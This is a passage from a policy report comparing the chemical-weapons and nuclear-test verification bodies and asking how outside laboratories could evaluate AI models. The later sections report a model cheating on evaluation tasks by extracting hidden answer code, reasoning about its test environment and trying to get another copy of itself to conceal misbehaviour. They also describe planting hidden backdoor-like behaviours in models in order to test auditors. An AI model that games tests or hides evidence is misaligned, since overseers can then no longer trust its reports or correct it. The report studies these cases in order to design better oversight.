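| Cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tonnes |

The same faint signal could therefore come from a small conventional blast, which the treaty permits, from a nuclear test of several hundred tonnes, or from an earthquake. Dando told Brumfiel that the nuclear yield could be as high as about a kiloton, based on his figure of "tens of tons" for an ordinary explosion.

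The rows for hard rock are probably more relevant to China than the one for salt, because China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, according to Liang. The record 70-fold reduction was in a salt dome. Rodgers and Bermudez do, however, consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake.

SWP multiplies the State Department's 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with conventional explosives are less powerful. This argument is circular, because the yield is large only if the explosion was decoupled, and the seismic data do not show that it was.

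#### The limits of hiding a test

Decoupling is also difficult because it requires a large cavity. Kitov estimates that a 1-kiloton explosion needs one with a radius of about 20 metres, which means removing some 33,000 cubic metres of rock. The required volume is proportional to the yield, so 300 tonnes would need about 10,000 cubic metres. Keeping a 10-kiloton explosion near the 500-tonne limit in hard rock would require a cavity more than 80 metres across. Decoupling is therefore a more plausible way to hide hundreds of tonnes than tens of kilotons.

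Hard rock is also risky for a tester because it usually has cracks, through which radioactive gas may reach the surface and reveal the test even if no distant seismometer recorded it. Thick salt contains the gas better. The Soviet Union once exploded a device in a salt cavity at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, and seismic stations outside the country did not detect it. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from the 2020 event, but a contained explosion could explain that as easily as an earthquake could.

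The official 500-tonne detection limit applies to explosions that are not decoupled, and North Korea's first test offers a rough check on it. Yao puts that explosion at 480 tonnes, and 22 stations recorded it when the network was far from complete, so the limit is credible for an ordinary test. A state that expects decoupling to reduce its signal tenfold or more could test well above the limit and expect to go undetected.

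Better data on decoupling would narrow these ranges. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives with radioactive tracers in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to get better at detecting decoupled explosions, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability*. The results will help the agency check its models, but they cannot provide a second good recording of the 2020 event.

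### What inspectors could have added

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have started by asking China for an explanation, directly or through the CTBTO. China might have produced a mine's blasting records or data from its own nearby seismometers. If the answer had not satisfied the United States, it could have requested an inspection.

Inspectors near the site could collect evidence that distant stations cannot. They could use sensitive seismometers to detect tiny aftershocks around a fresh cavity, and they could test gas from the soil for radioactive xenon or for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock. Argon-37 has a half-life of about 35 days, so it stays detectable for longer than most radioactive xenon. Finding either gas in the right place and proportions would be far better evidence of a nuclear explosion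 than a ratio of seismic waves at one station.

Inspectors would first need to know where to look. The treaty limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle about 36 kilometres across. The CTBTO's two locations are further apart than that, and the test site is further away still. The United States would presumably have chosen the test site. If the inspectors had found nothing there, they would have cleared only the area they searched.

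A positive result might not have ended the argument either. Rodgers and Bermudez note that the treaty does not define a nuclear test explosion. According to Liang, its negotiators all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. A government caught just above that threshold could claim that a permitted experiment had gone wrong.

The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the 2020 signal, when any xenon or argon-37 from that time had long since decayed. Any cavity and longer-lived radioactive debris would still be underground, but inspectors would probably have to drill to reach them.

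States can also invite visitors before the treaty enters into force. The Biden administration offered to show its Nevada test site to observers from China, France, Russia and Britain, according to SWP, but China and Russia declined.

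## Why the two bodies became technically strong, and what now strains them

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 argued that an overseer must do leading research. The OPCW and the CTBTO do little of it, so their competence needs another explanation. That competence may come from the kind of evidence they measure, from outside science and national laboratories, or from a narrow task that rival states carry out together. Steady funding and civil uses of the data may also have helped. The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful contrast because it has no verification body.

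### Evidence that stays the same

A nerve agent has the same mass in a Chinese laboratory as in an American one, and it does not behave differently because somebody is testing it. Observation does not change a seismic wave either, and stations in many countries record the same one. Chemists can store part of a sample and seismologists can archive a recording, so a government that doubts a result can have the evidence analysed again years later.

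This stability also makes it possible to grade the people who do the measuring, as the OPCW does in its proficiency tests. The CTBTO can calculate the locations of explosions whose true sites are known and compare the two.

Chemical weapons also change slowly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that this is why the OPCW's 1997 procedures largely still work. That is fair for routine inspections, although member states had to add the Novichok agents to the Convention's schedules after the Salisbury poisoning.

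Both bodies depend on the quality of the evidence an event leaves. A designated laboratory could trace the sarin from Khan Shaykhun through its impurities, but chlorine at Douma led to years of argument. The CTBTO located North Korea's 2017 test precisely, but it cannot tell what caused two tiny tremors in 2020. Each organisation had much the same methods and kind of staff in both of its cases, and the main difference was how distinctive a trace the event had left.

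### Science and laboratories outside the treaties

Neither secretariat had to invent its main methods. Food, drug and environmental laboratories were already using gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, and seismologists had long studied earthquakes. But much of modern seismology developed with money that governments spent to detect nuclear tests, so the field was only partly independent of arms control.

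The CTBTO's newer technologies give mixed evidence on whether a technically strong body needs a mature science to build on. Few people outside test monitoring needed to measure radioxenon, and the noble gas systems that measure it are the least complete part of the monitoring network. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) reports that a CTBTO specialist still described infrasound as a young technology in 2015. Yet the infrasound network is nearly complete and delivers a larger share of its data than the CTBTO's other networks do. An organisation can therefore help a young science to mature, given enough time.

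National laboratories contributed more consistently. In 2015 the CTBTO's whole budget was about $126 million, while the research branch of the US National Nuclear Security Administration that includes its test-detection office had $393 million. That branch also works on other problems, but its budget gives an idea of how much research a single government can pay for.

People also move between the national programmes and Vienna. Randy Bell, who directed the International Data Centre in 2015, had previously run the American test-detection office. Ted Bowyer, a physicist at a US national laboratory, chaired the panel of radionuclide experts that works with the CTBTO. CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) reports that Australia, France, South Korea and Russia lent experts or junior staff that year. France also lent a xenon detector for training.

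The OPCW relies on national laboratories even more directly, because they analyse the most important samples. The 1946 report was therefore right that somebody has to do leading research, but in these two fields the overseer did not have to do it.

### A narrow task, and rivals who share it

The test-ban treaty specifies which stations the CTBTO must build and where, and leaves states to judge suspicious events. William Potter, who directed a non-proliferation research centre in California, told Oleson that the organisation's "technical, as opposed to political, orientation" gave its data credibility. The OPCW's experience supports him, because governments dispute its findings about who used a chemical weapon much more than its findings about which chemical was used.

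A narrow task also gives staff practice. Nuclear tests are rare, but analysts in Vienna reviewed roughly 100 to 300 events a day in 2015, nearly all natural. When they analyse an earthquake, they practise the skills they would need to analyse an explosion. OPCW inspectors get similar practice from about 200 industry inspections a year.

On-site inspection of a suspected nuclear test lacks this advantage, because nobody can carry out a real inspection until the treaty enters into force. The CTBTO held full-scale field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014. Sri Lanka agreed to host the third but withdrew in February 2025, and the CTBTO then chose Namibia for 2026. Its roster has about 240 trained stand-in inspectors, nominated by member states or drawn from its own staff. Most of them probably have little experience of a complete inspection.

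Rivals have taken part in the measurements from the beginning. The Group of Scientific Experts brought both Cold War blocs into the same seismic trials, and Chinese and American chemists take turns helping to run the OPCW's proficiency tests. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, but two years later it was still lending staff to the CTBTO and had paid its annual dues in full, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025).

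Shared measurement improves methods because experts from hostile governments have a strong reason to look for errors. But those governments can still reject findings they dislike. Russia rejected the OPCW's conclusions on Douma even though Russian chemists belong to the organization's network.

### Help from a tsunami

Sensors built to detect nuclear tests also record earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and meteors. At first, some member states wanted the CTBTO's data used only for test monitoring. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, and the network had recorded the earthquake that caused it. Bell told Oleson that member states quickly changed their minds, and the CTBTO began working with tsunami warning centres. It reached new warning agreements with Cuba and Peru in 2025.

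This gives a host country its own reason to maintain a station. When the European Union and Italy paid for work at auxiliary seismic stations in Indonesia, the restored data also went to the national tsunami warning system. Outside scientists also help the CTBTO. Bell pointed out that the signal a researcher studies may be noise to a test monitor, so a better way to extract it can also help the CTBTO find smaller explosions.

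But civil uses came too late to explain why the network was good in the first place. By 2004 scientists had already designed it, tested a prototype and moved the software to Vienna. The OPCW also became competent, even though its sample results have little civilian use. It wins goodwill mainly through training and help with chemical emergencies.

### The treaty without a verification body

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, 22 years longer than the chemical treaty. It has no inspectors and no laboratory of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

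Member states have since returned to the subject in a working group that decides by consensus. It has 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). States set this limit partly because they were short of money and staff themselves. The CTBTO's technical working group met for only slightly longer in 2025, about 17 working days, but the CTBTO also has more than 300 people working between meetings.

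| Possible cause | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive, stable evidence | Yes, except for chemicals such as chlorine | Yes, except for small explosions | Rarely |
| Science that already existed | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Capable national laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow verification task in the treaty | Yes, later widened | Yes | No |
| Rivals measuring together | Yes | Yes | Not under the treaty |
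| Steady money for verification | Until recently | Mostly | No |
| Civil uses | Few | Many | Many |

Microbiology is a large science with excellent national laboratories, and public health gives governments a strong civilian reason to detect disease. Three of the seven possible causes were therefore present for biological weapons, but no verification body emerged, so those three are not enough.

Among other things, it lacked distinctive evidence. Anthrax bacteria occur naturally in soil, and a fermenter that can grow them can also make vaccines. A weapons programme can destroy its stock and later grow a new one from a few cells. Finding the organism is therefore much weaker evidence of a government's intentions than finding sarin.

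This may not have been decisive. The OPCW also inspects plants with civilian purposes, and biological inspectors could do something similar. The task, budget and joint measurements were missing because negotiators failed to agree on a protocol. Weak evidence made agreement harder, as the American objection shows, but so did commercial and military secrecy. It is not possible to tell from one failed negotiation which mattered more.

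### Seven years and out

Both secretariats are "non-career" organisations, so professional staff normally leave after about seven years. The OPCW adopted its limit in 1999, and OPCW (2003) confirms it. The limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services, but not support staff.

The argument for limiting how long staff can serve is that scientists who come from working laboratories bring current methods and later take home knowledge of verification. Regular departures also open posts to more nationalities and prevent a permanent group from controlling the organisation. A limit does less harm if the scarce knowledge is kept outside the secretariat. For example, much of the OPCW's expertise in analytical chemistry is in its designated laboratories.

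That protection does not extend to inspectors, because working in a national laboratory does not teach anyone to lead an OPCW inspection. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their service, 21 of them team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). With 103 inspector posts, a strict seven-year limit would mean about 15 departures in an average year, less than half the 2023 number. The departures also came just after the pandemic had given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain experience.

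Replacing experience takes time. Between the Executive Council's sessions of October 2025 and March 2026, 53 inspectors attended at least one course, for a total of 984 training days, or nearly 19 days each. Any inspectorate would need some of that training, but high turnover adds to it.

Member states have acknowledged the problem by making one exception after another. The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) let the Director-General extend some contracts until 2012 as a "one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". Five years later, the OPCW extended the same authority to 2016 in the same words, and more exceptions followed.

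| First adopted | Exception | Maximum at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Former inspectors may return for up to three years | 20% of inspector posts |
| 2023 | Staff may stay for up to three extra years, one year at a time | 10 people |
| 2025 | Former staff may return once, for another seven years | 20 posts |

If the OPCW used all three in full, with no overlap, they would cover about 50 people, or roughly a sixth of its professional posts. The exception for inspectors has been renewed four times and is due for review in 2026.

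In its 2023 decision, the OPCW said that the tenure limit "may pose limitations" on the secretariat's work (OPCW, 2023). The talks before it show why reform was slow. Most delegations wanted modest changes, according to *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023). Some opposed rehiring former staff because it could further disadvantage regions with few people in the secretariat. They blocked that proposal in 2023, but the OPCW later adopted a version with a cap of 20 and, normally, a break of at least three years before rehiring (OPCW, 2025).

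The CTBTO seems to apply its own limit more loosely. Delegations at the OPCW talks cited it as an example, and according to the 2023 decision, comparable non-career bodies are more flexible. Lassina Zerbo joined the CTBTO in 2004, served nine years before becoming its executive secretary in 2013, and was still there in 2020.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the OPCW's tenure limit as a cause of "brain drain", and the departures in 2023 support that claim. There is less evidence that the OPCW's work has suffered. It completed all 200 industry inspections planned for 2025, though the total is weak evidence of how well inexperienced teams carried them out.

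Recruitment does not appear to be failing. The CTBTO had 325 fixed-term staff at the end of 2025, 13 more than a year earlier, and under 5 per cent of its posts were vacant on average. At the OPCW, about 420 of 459 authorised posts were filled in 2017, according to IDSA (2017), which implies a vacancy rate of 8 or 9 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that arms control can recruit partly because specialists have few private-sector alternatives. Some do have them, since drug companies employ analytical chemists and Zerbo came from the mining industry.

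### Three billion dollars, not always on time

The CTBTO's budgets from 1997 through 2025 totalled $1.77 billion plus €1.18 billion, together worth about $3.15 billion, or an average of $108 million a year. About 80 per cent of the money went to verification. Few governments would have built such an expensive verification network without expecting others to keep paying their share.

The payments were less steady than the total suggests. By May 2007 the United States owed $38 million, more than a third of the CTBTO's annual budget, and had lost its vote (The Washington Times (2007)). The causes included the Bush administration's opposition to the treaty and a missed deadline for revising a budget request. An official said that no American could work at the CTBTO until the debt was paid, but the United States kept receiving the data. An administration hostile to the treaty could therefore easily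 tolerate the main penalty for not paying.

About 240 stations existed at the time, and the CTBTO warned that it could not finish the network without the overdue payments. It has since installed about 60 more, so the arrears did not stop construction, though they may have delayed it.

In July 2020 more than 70 states were behind on their dues to the test-ban organisation, partly because of the pandemic, according to Arms Control Today's *CTBTO Clears Path for Leadership Decision* (2020). The organisation was about to choose its next executive secretary, so the dispute over which debtors could vote became a fight over the leadership. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) describes the tension over the incumbent Lassina Zerbo's plan to seek a third term.

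Payments have worsened again. The CTBTO collected about 95 per cent of the dollar part of its dues in 2024 but only 84 per cent in 2025, and the euro part fell by a similar amount. If dues roughly equalled the budget, about $13 million and €9.5 million remained unpaid at the end of 2025. By then, 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full, but the United States had not. It had probably paid something, because its full share, nearly a quarter of dues in 2007, would exceed the shortfall. By 24 May 2026, 85 states had paid that year's dues in full, again without the United States (CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026)).

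#### Flat budgets and old stations

The CTBTO's members approved zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which keeps the budget at the same figure while inflation reduces what it can buy. The 2026 budget is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025 and only a tenth higher than in 2015. American consumer prices have risen by about a third since 2015.

That total counts one euro as one dollar. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the CTBTO's 2025 budget was worth about $149 million. It therefore exceeded the OPCW's budget by closer to 55 per cent than the 45 per cent that the official total implies.

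A flat budget is a particular problem for an aging network. About four-fifths of today's stations already existed in 2007. Staff have postponed replacing major equipment by extending its life, but the CTBTO no longer considers it viable to run equipment past its useful life. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025.

The CTBTO has put $558 million into its fund for installing and upgrading stations. If what the money bought lasts 20 years on average, a rough estimate is that replacing it would cost about $28 million a year at the original prices. The fund spent $23.5 million in 2025. Buildings last longer than instruments, which would lower the estimate, but inflation would raise it.

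Member states were entitled to a surplus of $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023, and let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of it, including $9.9 million for maintaining and renewing the network. This helped the CTBTO through a flat budget, but it cannot rely on having a surplus every year, especially when members pay their dues late.

#### The OPCW's shortfall

The OPCW had the same problem earlier. In 2021 its Director-General described "a decade of unmitigated loss of purchasing power" under zero nominal growth, according to The Trench. Member states then passed a budget with a limited adjustment for inflation, by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions.

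Member states also now regularly pay late. By the end of May 2022, income was already behind forecast, and OPCW (2022) warned that the secretariat might have to use its Working Capital Fund, a reserve for temporary cash shortages. In 2025 the secretariat drew €3.0 million from the fund, nearly 4 per cent of its annual budget, and narrowly avoided drawing more in November. The fund can only cover dues that are eventually paid. The gap that led to the pause in operations announced in November 2026 was far larger.

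In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the OPCW might not complete that year's industry inspections because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

#### What donors will pay for

Thirteen states gave the CTBTO money, equipment or services in 2025, and the European Union gave a substantial grant. Donors supported station repairs, software and the Namibian exercise. For the exercise, Canada promised radiation imagers and South Korea promised help with logistics.

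The OPCW depends on donors for larger projects. They paid for its new laboratory, and by March 2026 they had given €8.2 million to a trust fund to protect Ukraine against chemical attacks. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* also asked members for money and help in kind to deal with what remains of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

Donors choose what they support, and they fund a new building or work on a war in the news more readily than spare parts or an experienced inspector's salary. Gifts are therefore a poor substitute for regular dues. They can also make a neutral body look partial if most of the money comes from one group of states.

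### How much two successes can prove

The OPCW and the CTBTO share nearly all the possible causes of their strength, so comparing them can rule out very little. The comparison does show that civil uses of the data are not essential. Another cause, missing from the list, may be the unusually good relations among the major powers when governments completed both treaties between 1992 and 1996. But the biological weapons talks began in the same period and failed, so good relations were not enough.

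People also cite these two bodies because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found inspectors from an international institution in 47 per cent of the multilateral cases. Ranking those inspectorates by the quality of their work would test the causes of technical strength better than these two examples can.

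For now, the best way to judge what made the two bodies technically strong is to compare the tasks each does well with those it does poorly. This comparison most strongly supports the importance of distinctive evidence, because the same body does well when the trace is clear and poorly when it is faint. Timing supports the importance of national laboratories. Chemists were comparing results between countries before the OPCW existed, and seismologists had a working prototype of a monitoring system before the CTBTO existed, so the secretariats cannot have created that expertise. The biological weapons treaty shows that such expertise does little for verification until states give a permanent staff the job of organising it.

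The evidence on money is weaker. Both organisations stayed competent through years of late payments, which suggests that shortfalls do damage slowly, through postponed repairs and lost experience. But neither had previously faced a shortfall as large as the OPCW's in 2026.

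## Could AI models be tested by a network of qualified laboratories?

Much of the OPCW's technical strength comes from outside laboratories whose skill it tests regularly. Governments have the beginnings of a similar group for AI. Several run institutes that conduct evaluations, or structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In November 2024 these institutes formed an international network. Its members have tested the same models together, but nobody grades them on the results, and the network cannot make a company hand over a model.

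### The network of government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

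At the OPCW, Chinese and American chemists take turns checking each other's work, which makes it harder for either government to dismiss the method as the other side's. The AI network cannot offer that reassurance because China is not a member. Its American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would use the network to promote high-quality measurement, and also to "advocate for U.S. interests".

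The network has no power over companies, so each institute has to arrange its own access to their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. The European Union is the main exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

The network mainly produces guidance. In Seoul in 2026 it presented its first best-practice document, which covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep records. According to UK AISI, the members have not yet settled how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone.

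### Three institutes, one model, different scores

In the network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's freely available Llama 3.1 405B model on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

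| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

In mathematics, the gap between the first Singaporean and American results was 13 times the margin of error that the American team reported, even though both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. After comparing their code and the model's answers, the teams traced the differences to the limit on the length of an answer and to how the software extracted the final number from it.

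The reading test includes some questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The gap on this test arose because the American team chose to spend extra time refining its instructions and to have the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it only basic instructions.

The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may explain part of the gap.

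These were easy, well-known tests of a single model, run by teams that met every week. Results would probably differ more between laboratories working separately on harder questions. The network ran harder exercises in 2025, one on safety in ten languages and another on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercises resemble the Finnish-led trials that preceded the OPCW's graded tests.

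### How an AI proficiency test could work

The OPCW can grade a laboratory because the organiser knows what is in the sample. Nobody knows Llama's true reading ability, so the 2024 exercise could not show which institute was best at testing. An organiser could solve this by planting a known property in a model.

1. The organiser chooses a capable model whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its responses.
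2. One laboratory makes eight copies and trains a hidden property into some of them. One copy might write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. Another might solve a class of chemistry problems only after a password. The laboratory trains the remaining copies for just as long on harmless material, so that they serve as blanks.
3. A second laboratory, which knows the answers, confirms that the planted properties appear when they should and that the blanks do not have them.
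4. The participating laboratories receive the copies under code numbers, all with the same access, and have 15 days to examine them. They do not know which copies have a hidden property, or how many do.
5. For each copy, they either report that they found nothing or describe the property. They have to supply prompts that reproduce it and a second line of evidence, such as an analysis of the model's internal workings.
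6. The second laboratory grades the reports. As at the OPCW, a miss lowers the grade and a false positive means failure.

The organiser would need to set the difficulty carefully. Suppose a planted behaviour appears at random in one response out of 1,000. A laboratory that examines n responses will see it at least once with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 39 per cent for 500 responses and 95 per cent for about 3,000. Even a laboratory with excellent staff would therefore probably miss it if they stopped at 500. If the behaviour needs a trigger, such as a password, even a million responses to ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

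False positives are just as easy to produce. A laboratory might check each copy for 40 kinds of misbehaviour, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive for each. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one false positive on a blank is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. A strict penalty for false positives would push laboratories to confirm a suspicion before reporting it.

Models also have quirks that nobody planted, and a good laboratory might find one in a blank. If the organisers can reproduce the quirk in the original public model, they should not count it against the laboratory, just as the OPCW does not penalise reports of "non-scoring chemicals".

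### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers have already tried something close to this. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score another model's responses during training. The training material included invented documents claiming that reward models favour certain things, such as chocolate in recipes. The model then added chocolate to dishes whether or not it belonged there.

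Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as an ordinary customer does.

The experiment shows that skilled people can find a planted objective, which is the least a proficiency test would require. The lesson about access is plausible, but four teams are too few to prove it. Even if access had made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the one with the least access. The study also had no blank, so it could not measure how often auditors report an objective that isn't there.

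A more serious limitation is that the training data described the behaviour in writing, so a team with the data could search for it. If a commercial model acquired an unwanted objective by accident, there might be no such description to find. A laboratory could do well on planted objectives and still miss an accidental one. The OPCW's tests have less of this problem, because thiodiglycol is the same molecule whether an organiser added it to the soil or a mustard shell left it there.

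### Fixed weights, shifting results

In one respect a model is better evidence than a chemical sample. Its weights are a file, so an evaluator can copy them exactly, use a digital fingerprint to check that nobody has altered them, and repeat a test years later, whereas the nerve agent samples from Salisbury had weathered. But governments want to know how a model will behave, which also depends on the prompts, the tools it can use and the scoring rules.

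Scoring rules determined the result when METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable of their time), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR was measuring the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated on many tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

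| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It instead used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

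The three rules measure different things, so more computing power or better statistics would not settle which figure is right. A model that breaks into the test has not done the assigned task, but breaking in also takes skill. Chemists do not have this problem, because a soil sample cannot tamper with the equipment used to analyze it. A network of laboratories testing AI models could make its results comparable by agreeing on one rule in advance.

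Errors in a test can make a model look weaker than it is. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found material flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the automatic checks accepted only one particular way of writing the program and so rejected many correct solutions. The audit did not cover the other problems, so 82 is a minimum for the whole set.

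OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI, frontier models' pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The company then audited this test too and found flaws in roughly 30 per cent of the tasks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. A model that passed every sound task and no flawed ones would have scored only about 70 per cent, so models must have passed some flawed tasks, and at least some passes were not genuine solutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying answers from the projects' published histories.

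The OPCW avoids most such errors by having a second laboratory check each test and by letting participants comment before it publishes the grades. AI evaluators could adopt both practices cheaply. It is harder to know whether a result will hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

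### Why a failed test does not prove inability

A model that solves a hard problem without cheating clearly has the ability, but a failure shows only that this attempt did not bring the ability out. Evaluators use the word elicitation for the prompting, tools and tuning they use to get a model's best performance. The American institute's extra work on its instructions raised Llama's reading score more than nine points above the British result for the same model, so an evaluator who had seen only the British figure would have underestimated the model.

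An evaluation can also miss an ability if the model lacks a tool or is allowed too little reasoning. Safety training can hide an ability by making the model refuse, so METR received an extra version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI called "railfree", apparently meaning that its safeguards were removed. Even so, months after the evaluation, someone may find a better method that reveals a new ability in the same model.

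A model might also perform badly on purpose. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had tried to make another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was still easy to see. It would be more concerned if later models showed much less of it, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that an ordinary test before release could not settle whether they had, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

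The CTBTO also has to interpret negative results, but its hourly maps of detection capability show how much its instruments would have missed. Testing laboratories on models with planted abilities could give AI evaluators a rough equivalent. Suppose that 80 per cent of laboratories found a certain kind of hidden ability in past tests. If a new model had such an ability, the chance that three laboratories working independently would all miss it would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

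This figure is too optimistic if the laboratories tend to miss the same things. In the OPCW's 56th test, many laboratories missed the same chemical. AI evaluators read the same papers and often use the same software, so a network would need laboratories with different methods, not just more laboratories.

### Companies decide who gets in

OPCW inspectors have a right under the Convention to enter declared chemical plants, whereas most evaluators of frontier models need the developer's permission. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR said it had not changed any conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

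In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the AI companies made further commitments to outside evaluation. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

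Two of the six companies have made detailed arrangements. Anthropic announced on 18 September that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models. On 15 October it announced that METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

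| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to user data, legal information or details of model architecture |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Testing models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
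| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Covers a single training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own behaviour tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysing models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the September promises. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*. Anthropic may ask them to black out passages, but only in categories the two sides defined beforehand.

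OpenAI's programme is much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company sets different terms for each evaluator.

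OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators may also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. One rule deserves copying because it lets readers at least see where the evidence has a gap. If Apollo learns something from an employee and OpenAI refuses to confirm it formally, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

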